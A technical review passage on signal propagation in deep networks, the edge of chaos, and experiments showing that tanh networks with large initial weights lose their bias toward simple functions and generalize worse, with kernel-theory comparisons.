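| 0.79 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 3.22 |
| 5 | 5.87 |

A network is chaotic if its bias variance is below the value in the table. All the bias-free erf networks of Yang and Salman are chaotic, because their σ_w² was always at least 1. Their erf training runs used the 25 combinations of whole-number weight variances from 1 to 5 and bias variances from 0 to 4, and 13 of these are chaotic. At σ_w² = 1 or 2, a bias variance of 1 is enough to put the network in the ordered phase.

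### How many layers it takes

Close to the resting point, each layer multiplies the remaining gap between c and c* by the slope f′(c*). The gap therefore shrinks like exp(−ℓ/ξ_c) after ℓ layers, where

ξ_c = −1 / ln f′(c*).

*Deep Information Propagation* introduced this depth scale, the number of layers over which the difference between one pair of inputs and another shrinks by a factor of e. It grows without limit as the settings approach the edge of chaos from either side. On the edge, the decay is slower than exponential. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) proved in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* that for smooth activation functions such as tanh, the correlation approaches 1 at the rate 1/ℓ.

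For erf without biases the correlation map has a closed form,

f(c) = arcsin(s·c) / arcsin(s), with s = 2q* / (1 + 2q*).

At σ_w² = 4 the settled length is q* = 2.51, so s = 0.834 and χ = 1.53. The slope at c = 0 is s/arcsin(s) = 0.846, and the depth scale is 6.0 layers. Two seven-bit inputs that differ in one bit start with a correlation of 0.71. Under the full recursion, this correlation falls to 0.56 after two hidden layers, 0.17 after ten and 0.004 after 32.

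Larger weights speed this up, but only to a point. As σ_w grows, s approaches 1 and the slope at zero approaches 2/π, so ξ_c cannot fall below about 2.2 layers. A shallow network with very large weights therefore still preserves most of the similarity between its inputs. Making the prior uniform takes both depth and large weights, and depth contributes more.

### From uncorrelated outputs to equal probabilities

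Mingard and colleagues turn this into a statement about P(f) in their supplementary notes. Take m inputs and let the width, the depth and σ_w all go to infinity. The covariance between the outputs on two different inputs goes to zero, while the variance of each output stays at q*. The conjugate kernel K becomes q* times the identity matrix. A Gaussian vector y of outputs has a density proportional to exp(−½ yᵀK⁻¹y), and with a diagonal K this splits into a product of m separate factors, one per input. The outputs are then independent, and each is positive with probability ½. So every labelling of the m inputs has the same probability,

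P(f) = 2⁻ᵐ.

The neural tangent kernel has a similar limit.

The condition σ_w → ∞ is needed because all inputs receive the same biases, which keeps c* positive at any finite σ_w. For erf with σ_b² = 1, c* is 0.79 at σ_w² = 4, 0.23 at σ_w² = 16 and 0.05 at σ_w² = 64. Without biases, c* is 0 for every tanh or erf network in the chaotic phase, so infinite width and depth are enough.

When c* is positive, the prior favours functions that give most inputs the same label. In an infinitely deep network every pair of inputs has the same correlation, so each output is the sum of a random number shared by all inputs and another drawn separately for each input. The shared number pushes all the outputs towards the same sign. P(f) then depends only on how many ones f has. Constant functions become more likely, but among functions with equally many ones, regular strings are no more likely than patternless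 ones. At σ_w² = 4 and σ_b² = 1, well inside the chaotic phase, about one infinitely deep network in five would still give all 128 seven-bit inputs the same label. The chaotic phase therefore gives a uniform prior only when the biases are small.

If the biases grow with the weights, c* stays above zero. Mingard and colleagues drew the biases of their random networks with σ_b = 0.1σ_w, so c* levels off near 0.027 for very large weights. Over 128 outputs, even this small c* makes a constant function roughly 10²¹ times as likely as under a uniform prior. Its probability is still only about 10⁻¹⁸, so it would never turn up in a sample and would have little effect on learning a function with a mixture of labels.

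Opposite inputs are the other exception. Without biases, an odd activation function gives f(−1) = −1, so the formula 2⁻ᵐ holds only for sets of inputs with no opposite pairs. Inputs coded as zeros and ones contain no opposite pairs, but a network without biases outputs exactly 0 for the all-zeros input, which counts as the label 0. Every function it can compute therefore begins with a zero, leaving at most 2¹²⁷ functions.

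The depth a network needs for a nearly uniform prior depends on the number of inputs, m. Each output is correlated with m − 1 others, and these small correlations add up, so the prior is close to uniform only when m times the typical correlation is small. That takes roughly ξ_c · ln m layers. With 128 inputs and ξ_c = 6, the estimate is 29 layers, close to the 32 that Yang and Salman used.

This makes such networks hard to train. *Deep Information Propagation* reports that gradient methods could train fully connected tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on two image datasets only when the depth was no more than about 6ξ_c. A network that has lost the information about which inputs are similar cannot use it in its output, and the gradients of similar examples no longer agree. The gradients also explode in the chaotic phase, because each layer multiplies their squared size by χ during backpropagation.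 For erf at σ_w² = 4, this is a factor of nearly a million over 32 layers. For 128 inputs, the prior is nearly flat at 29 layers, which is just below the limit of 6ξ_c. For 10,000 inputs, a nearly flat prior would take more than 9ξ_c. By this rough estimate, a plain fully connected network cannot have a flat prior over a large set of images and still be trainable, so experiments on images have to use a prior that is only partly flattened.

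The estimate ξ_c · ln m gives the depth at which the bias is nearly gone, but not how it fades before then. Mingard and colleagues describe it as an open question how quickly the bias disappears as a network moves further into the chaotic phase. At infinite width, one can compute the kernel for any depth and σ_w, so the decay of the correlations is known. But there is no known formula relating those correlations to the slope of P(f) against complexity, which the prior-based account uses, so the bias of a network with ten layers and σ_w = 2 has to be measured by sampling.

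### Why ReLU networks keep their bias

ReLU is not odd, and its correlation map without biases is

f(c) = (√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) · c) / π.

This map does not depend on the weight variance. Two uncorrelated signals leave a layer with a correlation of 1/π, or 0.32. The correlation between inputs that differ in one bit rises from 0.71 to 0.76 after one hidden layer and 0.80 after two, whereas the erf network lowered it. The map lies above the diagonal for all c < 1 and has a slope of exactly 1 at c = 1, so correlations slowly approach 1 whatever σ_w is. Hayou and colleagues found that the remaining gap shrinks as 9π²/(2ℓ²) with depth ℓ.

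Large weights in a ReLU network lengthen the signal but do not scramble it. Each layer multiplies q by σ_w²/2 and adds σ_b², so the length grows without limit when σ_w² is above 2. *Deep Information Propagation* leaves ReLU out of its framework because of this growth. Hayou and colleagues show that the edge of chaos for ReLU is the single point σ_w² = 2, σ_b = 0, where the length stays constant, whereas the edge for tanh is a curve that extends to every bias variance.

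When a ReLU network represents a Boolean function, only the sign of its output matters. Because relu(au) = a · relu(u) for every positive a, multiplying all the weights of a bias-free network with L layers of weights by a only multiplies the output by a^L. P(f) is therefore exactly the same for every σ_w, at any width and depth. If the network has biases of fixed variance, raising σ_w reduces their relative effect, and the prior moves towards the bias-free one, which is still far from uniform.

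Increasing the initial weights of a ReLU network leaves its prior over Boolean functions unchanged, so the network is useful as a control. Larger weights still affect training by changing the scale of the outputs and gradients. If generalization still gets worse in a ReLU network, a change in the prior cannot be the cause.

### Networks of 40 or 200 neurons per layer

All the boundaries above assume infinite width. But Mingard and colleagues used networks 40 neurons wide for Boolean functions, as Valle Pérez and colleagues had, and 200 neurons wide for images. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated how the boundary moves in finite-width networks.

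The calculation follows the logarithm of the squared distance between two nearby inputs. At infinite width every layer adds ln χ to it. At width N the step depends on an average over N neurons, which fluctuates from layer to layer, so the logarithm performs a random walk. The average step is

ln χ + a₁/N

with a negative number a₁ that depends on the activation function and the settings. It is negative because the logarithm of a fluctuating quantity is on average smaller than the logarithm of its mean. If layers multiply the distance by 1.1 or by 0.9 with equal chance, the mean distance stays constant, yet one layer of each kind leaves only 0.99 of it. In most networks the distance therefore shrinks, and a few in which it grows hold up the mean. Researchers had disagreed about whether the boundary moves at all, and Caesar traces the dispute to this difference: calculations had followed the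 mean over networks, and simulations the typical network.

In a typical network of finite width N, the edge of chaos lies at a larger weight variance than at infinite width. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05 the shift is about 8/N. Without biases it is larger and shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/√N. In both simulations and theory, the edge is then at σ_w² = 1.52 for width 32, 1.30 for width 64 and 1.13 for width 256. Caesar gives no figures for widths 40 and 200, but interpolation gives σ_w² near 1.4 and 1.15, or σ_w of about 1.2 and 1.07 instead of 1.

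The correction matters most for the trained tanh networks with σ_w = 1. Mingard and colleagues place these on the edge of chaos, since they start without biases, but at width 40 they are slightly inside the ordered phase. The correction has little effect on the settings meant to destroy the bias toward simple functions. For erf at σ_w² = 4 and width 40, Caesar's formula lowers ln χ from 0.43 to about 0.34, so the network is still firmly chaotic.

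The spread between networks may matter more than the shift. The variance of the walk grows by about 4/N per layer near the edge. After ten layers, the logarithm of the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 1 at width 40 and below 0.5 at width 200. At width 40, the logarithms for two networks drawn with the same σ_w typically differ by about 1.4, so one network separates a pair of inputs about twice as far as the other. In a simulation at width 64, two fifths of the variance was common to all pairs of inputs in a network. P(f) for a narrow network is therefore a mixture over networks that scramble their inputs to different degrees, and the Gaussian calculation with a single kernel only approximates it. The approximation is worst for deep, narrow networks and fairly good for two layers of 40.

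## Tanh networks trained on Boolean functions with small and large initial weights

By the estimates above, a ten-layer tanh network with large weights has a much flatter prior than a ReLU network, and gradient methods can still train it. Mingard and colleagues used such networks to test the prior-based account. They raised σ_w, measured how P(f) changed, and trained networks of the same shape on Boolean functions that ranged from very simple to patternless.

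### Design of the experiment

The networks had seven binary inputs, ten hidden layers of 40 tanh neurons each, and one output. A network of this size can provably represent all 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of those inputs, so any failure on a target function has another cause. To estimate the prior, Mingard and colleagues drew 10⁸ sets of random weights at values of σ_w from 1 to 8 and recorded which function each set computed.

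For each target function, they picked 64 of the 128 inputs at random as the training set, started from fresh random weights, and trained until the network first labelled all 64 correctly. They then measured the error on the other 64 inputs, and repeated this 1000 times. They used the variant of SGD that concentrates on wrongly labelled examples, with cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct label and keeps falling as outputs of the right sign grow. They compared the networks with an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that agree with the training labels and so gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average.

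Mingard, Rees and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information* that the random networks used to measure the prior had small biases, with a standard deviation of a tenth or a fifth of σ_w, while the trained networks started with none. Biases push the outputs towards a common label, so at σ_w = 8 the trained networks probably started from a somewhat flatter prior than the measured one. The group tried other bias sizes and saw no substantial change, particularly after training.

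The choice of targets matters more, because the simple targets in the main experiment give almost every input the same label, which suits a prior that favours constant functions. To get functions of many complexities, Mingard and colleagues took strings with a chosen number of ones, shuffled each a million times, and sorted the results by LZ complexity. A shuffled string has low complexity only if nearly all its digits are the same. Two ones among 126 zeros give a complexity of about 30, and eight ones give about 65. On the simplest targets, a learner that always answered 0 would be wrong less than 2% of the time. They acknowledge the skew. In a separate experiment, described below, they used repeating patterns such as 10011010 written sixteen times, which are simple and have as many ones as zeros.

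### Errors on simple and complex targets

On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 generalized much worse than those with σ_w = 1. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex targets. Generalization worsened steadily as σ_w increased from 1 to 8. In a grid of depths and weight variances, networks further into the chaotic phase generalized worse, whether because of greater depth or larger weights.

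The group also recorded which function each network learned, for targets of complexity 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5. At σ_w = 1, the function learned most often was typically simpler than the target, leaving out some of its exceptions. At σ_w = 8, networks typically learned functions more complex than the target, with exceptions that the target lacks. The pattern was the same when all 1000 runs used a single training set, so the variation in learned functions comes from the initial weights and not just from the choice of examples.

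By the no-free-lunch theorems, the σ_w = 1 network's success on some functions must come with worse performance on others. There are only 65,536 Boolean functions on four bits, so 10⁸ samples are enough to measure the probability of even quite improbable ones. At σ_w = 1, some functions were much rarer than they would be under a uniform prior, and Mingard and colleagues expect the network to do worse than guessing on them. They saw this happen on five bits with the parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones is even.

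### Counting functions at each complexity

Mingard and colleagues explain the gap by the number of functions at each level of complexity. There are 2ᴷ descriptions that are K bits long, so the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. Louis puts it in terms of compression in the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam’s razor*: half of all strings of a given length compress by at most one bit, and three quarters by at most two. If the probability of a function falls with its complexity as 2^(−αK), then

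P(K) ∝ 2ᴷ · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

With α = 1 the two trends cancel, so a random network is as likely to compute a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 120, even though 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions have complexity 120. The measured P(K) at σ_w = 1 is nearly flat. With α = 0.9, P(K) rises by a factor of 2^12.8, about 7,000, over 128 bits, and half of all random networks compute functions within ten bits of the maximum complexity.

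These figures describe random networks, and training removes most of the functions they count. To see what α does to a learner, one can count the near misses that survive. Take a simple target and a function that differs from it on r of the 128 inputs. Describing that function takes a description of the target plus a list of the exceptions, which costs about log₂(128 choose r) extra bits. Its prior probability is therefore lower than the target's by a factor of (128 choose r)^α. It fits the 64 training examples only if all r exceptions fall on unseen inputs, which is true of (64 choose r) such functions. Together they weigh

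(64 choose r) / (128 choose r)^α

as much as the target itself. For α = 1 this is close to 2⁻ʳ, so functions with one error weigh half as much as the target and functions with two errors a quarter as much. A learner that samples from the posterior then finds the exact target about half the time and makes one error on average. For smaller α the near misses gain weight, and the average number of errors goes up.

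A second group of functions is unrelated to the target and fits the 64 labels by chance, with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. These functions dominate once the target is so complex that its own prior probability is very low. The table shows both effects for an idealized complexity measure K, with exactly 2ᴷ functions at each complexity from 0 to 127 and a prior that depends only on K. LZ values are higher than idealized ones, so the last column can't be read directly as LZ complexity.

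| P(f) falls as | Rise in P(K) over 128 bits | Random networks in the simpler half of the range | Average errors on 64 unseen inputs, simple target | Target complexity at which lucky fits take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−K) | none | 50% | 1 | 58 |
| 2^(−0.9K) | 7,000 times | 1% | 2 | 55 |
| 2^(−0.8K) | 5 × 10⁷ times | 0.01% | 5 | 49 |
| 2^(−0.65K) | 3 × 10¹³ times | 0.00002% | 12 | 42 |

Louis writes that slight deviations from the exponential bias severely impair generalization on simple functions. By this estimate, that is too strong for α = 0.9, which adds one error in 64. The harm is severe at α = 0.65, where the learner gets about a fifth of the unseen inputs wrong on targets that a learner with α = 1 masters. Generalization worsens gradually, as it did in the group's grid of depths and weight variances.

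Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, restates the condition in terms of rank. If there are about 2ᴷ functions up to complexity K, a function of that complexity ranks around 2ᴷ in order of probability, so a prior that falls as 2⁻ᴷ falls as 1/rank. This is Zipf's law, which Valle Pérez and colleagues had seen in their ReLU networks. According to Mingard, a prior that falls more slowly than 1/rank guarantees a generalization error above zero, while one that falls faster underfits many targets.

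### A bias of 10²⁵ that is too weak

The network with σ_w = 8 still strongly prefers simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times likelier than the average function, whose probability is 2⁻¹²⁸, or 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Each of them therefore has a probability near 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is about one in thirty trillion random networks. A prior falling exactly as 2⁻ᴷ would give the simplest functions an advantage of about 10³⁶, eleven orders of magnitude larger. The network's advantage of 10²⁵ corresponds to α of about 0.65, the last row of the table. There are so few simple functions that their combined probability is still small.

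The figure of 10²⁵ is an extrapolation. At σ_w = 8 and ten layers, no function appeared twice in 10⁸ samples, so the group could not estimate the probability of a single function by counting repeats. They instead estimated P(K), extrapolated it linearly on a logarithmic scale down to the simplest functions, and divided by the number of functions at each complexity. On five bits, where 10⁸ samples are enough to reach the constant functions at σ_w = 8, P(K) grew exponentially, which supports the extrapolation.

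Part of the advantage probably comes from the biases in the sampled networks. By the earlier estimate, biases of a tenth of σ_w can alone make a constant function about 10²¹ times more likely, though they have little effect on the probability of other simple functions. The trained networks started without biases, so the value of α that applies to them may be well below 0.65.

### Learners with a ceiling on complexity

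A network trained by gradient descent differs from an unbiased learner in many ways besides its preference for simplicity, so Mingard and colleagues built a learner that differs only in that preference. It is restricted to functions with LZ complexity up to a ceiling K_M, keeps those with the lowest training error, and picks one uniformly at random. Training on 100 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs leaves 28 unseen, so 2²⁸ functions (about 270 million) agree with the training labels, few enough for the group to go through one by one.

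When the ceiling was below the complexity of the target, the learner usually could not fit the training set. Its error on unseen inputs was lowest when the ceiling equalled the target's complexity and then grew in proportion to the ceiling. A standard bound from learning theory has the same shape. If H is the set of allowed functions and at least one of them fits all m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most about

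(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Since |H| is about 2^K_M, each extra bit in the ceiling K_M adds ln 2/100, or about 0.007, to the bound. Raising the ceiling from 40 to 120 bits adds 0.55, which puts the bound above the error of random guessing.

The bound depends on how many functions the learner allows, not on whether they are simple. A learner restricted to 2⁴⁰ patternless functions would have the same guarantee if one of them fitted the data. Mingard and colleagues make this point about a well-known 1987 result called "Occam's Razor", which readers often take as a proof that simple hypotheses generalize better. Limiting complexity helps only because the target is simple, so the prior-based account depends on its claim about real data as much as on its claim about networks.

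The group applied the same ceiling to neural networks by training thousands of them and discarding those that learned functions with complexity above K_M. At σ_w = 1, the ceiling had little effect once it was above the target's complexity, because these networks rarely learn complex functions. At σ_w = 8, complex functions remain common, so the error grew as the ceiling rose and could be as large as the unbiased learner's. A low ceiling left no σ_w = 8 networks. Among 10⁴ networks that fitted the same 100 of 128 labels in one such experiment, those with σ_w = 8 all learned functions with complexity of about 70 or more, while those with σ_w = 1 all learned functions with complexity of about 70 or less.

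The large-weight networks did worse than the estimate of 10²⁵ implies. With 100 examples and α = 0.65, counting near misses gives the exact target about one time in five. The small-weight networks all stayed below 70, so the target was presumably simple, yet the σ_w = 8 networks never came near it in 10⁴ attempts. Either their effective prior was flatter than the estimate suggests, which the missing biases would explain, or training made the result worse.

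The σ_w = 1 network can also generalize poorly on a target that looks simple if the target has a small prior probability P(f). One example is the five-bit function 1001 repeated eight times, which random networks never produced. When trained on 16 of its 32 values, the σ_w = 1 network did not generalize well. This supports the prior-based account, because P(f) predicts the poor result and LZ complexity does not. The network did learn the seven-bit version of the pattern from 100 examples, perhaps because it had seen most of the inputs.

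### Predicting the trained distribution from the prior

A Bayesian calculation, which contains no optimizer, can test whether the large-weight networks failed only because they were hard to optimize. For a function f that gets a fraction ε(f) of all inputs wrong, the chance that it fits m random examples is about (1 − ε(f))ᵐ. Averaged over training sets, Bayes' rule then gives

P(f | S) ≈ P(f) · (1 − ε(f))ᵐ / P(S).

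Evaluating this for all 2¹²⁸ functions is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues grouped the functions by complexity K. At each K they took the five functions with the fewest errors, averaged (1 − ε)ᵐ over them, and multiplied the result by the measured P(K). To find those five, they searched every function that differs from the target on up to five inputs and sampled functions further away. The likelihood depends only on the target and the size of the training set, and the prior P(K) depends only on the network, so changing σ_w from 1 to 8 changes only the prior.

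The predicted distributions matched the main features of those produced by training for all three targets and for 32, 64 and 100 examples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more, averaged 0.27 and 0.28 in two comparisons between prediction and training. It averaged 2.26 between the networks trained at σ_w = 1 and those trained at σ_w = 8. Using one or fifty functions at each complexity instead of five made little difference.

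The agreement is only approximate. One of the journal's referees asked for a statistical test to show that prediction and training do not differ significantly, but in the tests the group added, the means differed, with t-values above 3 in all but two cases. The formula (1 − ε)ᵐ is also inaccurate when the training set is a large part of the input space, because the examples are drawn without repetition. It gives a function with five errors a probability of 0.078 of fitting 64 examples, but the exact figure is 0.029. With 100 examples, the formula's result is about fifty times too high. The calculation therefore gives too much weight to complex functions that make few errors. It also predicts only the distribution of complexities, not the particular functions.

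Still, the calculation approximately reproduces the failure at σ_w = 8 without reference to gradient descent. If the large-weight networks had failed only because of the optimizer, the Bayesian calculation should have predicted a much better result than training gave. A near-exact calculation for squared-error loss, using networks 16,384 neurons wide in which only the last layer learns, also agreed closely with the trained networks, which were 64 neurons wide in that test. This system is small enough to be a favourable case, so the agreement doesn't settle how closely training in general resembles sampling from the prior.

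### Smaller weights, ReLU networks and squared error

During review, Mingard and colleagues added experiments that vary the initial weights without flattening the prior. In the ordered phase, they reduced σ_w to 0.5, 0.1 and the limit of very small weights, where tanh, and therefore the whole network, is effectively linear. The prior changed very little, becoming slightly less biased towards simplicity in the linear limit. Generalization also hardly changed, and trained networks at σ_w = 0.1 behaved much like those at σ_w = 1.

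This fits the account, because the prior and the performance both stayed the same. But a ten-layer network at σ_w = 0.1 starts out almost exactly linear, and a linear network cannot compute most Boolean functions. Since the trained networks still fitted training labels from complex targets, training must have moved them to functions that the initial prior almost never produces. The rule that training reproduces the prior's proportions therefore cannot be literally true in this regime.

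ReLU networks are the better control because larger weights scale up their outputs without changing their prior over functions. In a ReLU network with ten hidden layers and no biases, doubling σ_w multiplies the output by 2¹¹, or about 2,000. If large random outputs caused poor generalization, larger weights should hurt ReLU networks at least as much as tanh networks, whose activations cannot exceed 1.

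The result depended on the loss function. Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network with the Adam optimizer on 32, 64 and 100 examples:

| Loss | Tanh, larger σ_w | ReLU, larger σ_w |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | generalizes much worse | still generalizes well, with modest changes |
| Squared error | generalizes worse | generalizes worse |

With cross-entropy, the ReLU control behaves as the account predicts, and increasing the initial weights hurts performance only where it changes the prior. With squared error, ReLU networks also get worse although their prior stays fixed, so something other than the prior must be responsible. The group attributes this to scale. Squared error has targets of exactly +1 or −1, so the size of the initial output matters, and networks with large weights settle on solutions that separate the two classes by a narrow margin. Cross-entropy has its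 targets at infinity and is much less sensitive to scale.

In the squared-error column, the flat prior and the scale of the outputs both push tanh networks towards worse generalization, and these runs don't show how much each contributes. Any experiment that changes σ_w and reports only the test error could have the same problem. The cross-entropy comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the prior matters by itself, but it doesn't rule out every alternative, because a chaotic tanh network differs from a ReLU network in more than P(f). Its gradients on similar inputs also become unrelated, and the neural tangent kernel flattens along with the conjugate kernel. A network with a flat prior may generalize poorly because training handles every input as if it were unrelated to the others.

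### Inputs of 128 bits

In the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the article, one referee objected that nobody uses a network of ten 40-neuron layers on seven bits. Mingard and colleagues answered that the network is small by engineering standards but still poses the full problem, since 2⁶⁴ functions fit its training data. They compared it with the Ising model, a simplified model that physicists use to study magnetism. They also ran a larger test.

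The larger networks took 128 bits as input and had ten layers of 256 tanh neurons. The group trained them on 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 random examples, a tiny fraction of the 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and tested them on 1,024 new ones. The targets were the value of the first bit, the parity of the first three bits, the parity of all 128 bits, and random labels. Networks with σ_w = 1 or 2 learned the easiest target, while those with larger weights began to learn it only with enough training data. No network learned the complex targets.

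The test extends the main finding to a case in which memorizing most of the input space is impossible. The extension is limited, however, because there are too many inputs to list the functions or measure their LZ complexity, and the ranking of targets from easy to hard rests on judgement. Networks with σ_w = 2 still succeed on the first-bit target, which fits the gradual loss of bias in the chaotic phase. The recovery with more data is also expected from the counting argument, because each additional example halves the number of functions that fit the data by chance.

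### Referees on the transition to chaos and on kernel theory

During peer review, a reviewer noted that earlier work on very wide networks had found the best settings close to the edge of chaos, and asked where this transition lay in these experiments and whether anything special happened there. Mingard and colleagues replied that the transition is sharp only at infinite depth, where a tanh network must have σ_w = 1 to be trainable. In a ten-layer network, the change is gradual. P(K) stays approximately flat below σ_w = 1 and departs appreciably from flat only at about 1.5. They expect the departure to occur closer to 1 in deeper networks.

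This agrees with the kernel calculations. When σ_w is just above the boundary, ten layers are too few to erase the correlations between inputs, and the boundary for a typical network of width 40 is closer to 1.2 than to 1. The result also fits the prior-based account, which links performance to the measured shape of P(K) and doesn't require anything special to happen at the transition.

The reviewer's main objection was that kernel theory might already answer the question. Very wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, which have a detailed theory of generalization. In this theory, a kernel generalizes well when a few of its eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues are enough to express the target, a property called task-model alignment. A flat kernel doesn't meet this condition for any target, so the theory would have predicted the failure at σ_w = 8 without using complexity.

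Mingard and colleagues accepted that the theory can calculate the error, but replied that it does not explain why a network and a task should be aligned. They argued that explaining this requires looking at the functions the network could have learned but did not, and they regard the cancellation between 2⁻ᴷ and 2ᴷ as the missing part of the explanation. They said they had tried to derive something similar for continuous functions but had not succeeded. The reviewer was satisfied and recommended publication.

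The reply is right about what the eigenvalues leave out, but the two explanations overlap more than it suggests. At infinite width the conjugate kernel fully determines P(f), so a prior that falls as 2⁻ᴷ is a property of the kernel, not a competing cause. The reply also replaces one open question with another. Kernel theory doesn't explain why real tasks line up with the large eigenvalues, and the counting argument doesn't explain why those tasks have low complexity. The seven-bit experiments can't answer either question because the experimenters chose the target functions.

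## Image classifiers and kernel predictors in the chaotic phase

Image datasets are a less artificial test than the seven-bit targets of whether a flatter prior does harm, because their labels weren't chosen for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues trained ordinary tanh networks on images at several weight variances. Researchers at Google had earlier worked out how training affects very wide networks at every depth and weight variance. Their theory is more exact, but it applies to networks that behave like fixed kernels.

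### Tanh networks on digits and photographs

Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles described by 3,072 numbers each. Both datasets have ten classes. The networks had tanh activations, 200 neurons per layer and between 2 and 10 hidden layers. Each network trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using SGD on the cross-entropy loss, until it first labelled every training image correctly.

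The error on new images rose with σ_w and with depth on both datasets, much as it had for the simpler Boolean targets. All the networks fitted their training data, so the larger errors don't come from a failure to train. The learning rate is a possible confound. The largest stable rate falls as a network becomes more chaotic, so using 0.001 for every network brings those with large weights closer to that limit. However, the group reports that the results held when the learning rate, batch size and width changed.

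There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 images with ten classes, so the group could not repeat the Bayesian calculation that had predicted the Boolean results. They argue instead from the similarity between the image and Boolean experiments, which is a weaker argument because anything that makes large weights harmful would produce the same curves.

### Critical samples and corrupted labels

Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with the critical sample ratio (CSR) because Lempel-Ziv complexity requires outputs in a natural order, which a set of images does not have. An image is critical if changing each pixel by at most a small fixed amount can change the label the network gives it. The CSR is the share of critical images in a sample, and it estimates how dense the class boundaries are in the region where the data lie.

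The group drew 20,000 sets of random weights for ten-layer networks and computed the CSR on 1,000 MNIST images. Complex functions, those with a high CSR, were far more probable at σ_w = 2 than at σ_w = 1. This result follows almost directly from the definition of the chaotic phase. In a very wide erf network with σ_w² = 4 and no biases, two inputs with a correlation of 0.9999 receive outputs of opposite sign about 0.5% of the time with no hidden layers and nearly 4% of the time with ten.

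The CSR also cannot support the counting argument from the Boolean experiments, which requires the number of functions at each complexity. Two networks can label all 1,000 images identically and still have different ratios, because the CSR depends on what a network does between the images. The image experiment therefore shows that the prior shifts in the direction the account requires, but not that a balance between 2⁻ᴷ and 2ᴷ explains the good performance at σ_w = 1. Mingard and colleagues note in their supplement that the CSR agrees well with other complexity measures on Boolean functions, and that to their knowledge nobody has made such comparisons on popular image datasets.

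The group varied the complexity of the target by replacing 25% or 50% of the training labels with wrong ones. Recording which 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and which wrong class each has, takes about 1,600 bits. Doing the same for 500 wrong labels takes about 2,600 bits, and recording a completely random labelling takes about 3,300. The group trained 1,000 networks on each version and tested them on 1,000 other images. The networks with the stronger bias toward simplicity did much better on the true labels, but their advantage shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, which matches the pattern for Boolean functions. The exact set-up is uncertain because the supplement describes the CSR experiments as using two-class MNIST with 10,000 training and 100 test images.

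The prior-based account also depends on the image data being simple. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images vary along only about 15 effective dimensions and CIFAR-10 images along about 35. These estimates support the claim that the images are simple, but they don't measure the complexity of the rule that assigns the labels.

### How depth changes the neural tangent kernel

A very wide network trained in small steps on squared error learns like a kernel method whose kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, used this to calculate how training and generalization change with depth. Let Θ be the table of NTK values between the m training inputs, Θ_new the table between new inputs and training inputs, Y the training labels and η the learning rate. Averaged over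 random starts, the outputs after training for a time t are

on the training inputs: (I − e^(−ηΘt)) Y

on new inputs: Θ_new Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘt)) Y

where I is the identity matrix. The exponential vanishes as training continues. The network then reproduces Y on the training inputs and predicts Θ_new Θ⁻¹ Y on new ones. Xiao and colleagues call Θ_new Θ⁻¹ the mean predictor. It contains the weight that each training label has in each prediction.

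As in Yang and Salman's experiments, each part of the error shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, and the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, here to about 2/λ_max. The slowest part of the error therefore takes time proportional to the condition number κ = λ_max/λ_min to shrink. Generalization depends on whether the mean predictor still gives different outputs for different new inputs.

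Both follow from the recursion for the NTK. Once the signal length has settled at q*, each layer multiplies the NTK value of an input with itself by χ and adds q*. In the chaotic phase χ is above 1, so this value grows without limit:

Θˡ(x, x) = q* (χˡ − 1) / (χ − 1).

For two different inputs, each layer multiplies their entry in Θ by the slope of the correlation map and adds their covariance. The slope approaches f′(c*), which is below 1, so the entry levels off at c*q*/(1 − f′(c*)). In a deep enough network, the diagonal entries of Θ are much larger than the rest, and Θ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

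On the edge of chaos, the kernel's value for an input with itself grows in proportion to depth, and its value for two different inputs grows a third as fast. The second value grows more slowly because the slope at layer k is about 1 − 2/k, so only a fraction (k/ℓ)² of what layer k added is left by layer ℓ. These fractions add up to about ℓ/3. In the ordered phase, all kernel entries approach the same number.

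| | Ordered phase | Edge of chaos | Chaotic phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK value of an input with itself | levels off at q*/(1 − χ) | ℓq* | grows as χˡ |
| NTK value of two different inputs | levels off at the same number | ℓq*/3 | levels off |
| Condition number | grows at least as fast as χ⁻ˡ/ℓ | approaches (m + 2)/2 | approaches 1 |
| Average prediction on new inputs | approaches a limit that depends on the data | shrinks as 1/ℓ | shrinks as ℓ(f′(c*)/χ)ˡ |

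A condition number near 1 makes training easy. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 images, using all of them in every step, with a learning rate a tenth of the maximum. If the network is deep and chaotic, each part of its error shrinks by a factor of e in about 5 steps. On the edge of chaos, most parts take about 2,500 steps. In the ordered phase, the number of steps grows exponentially with depth.

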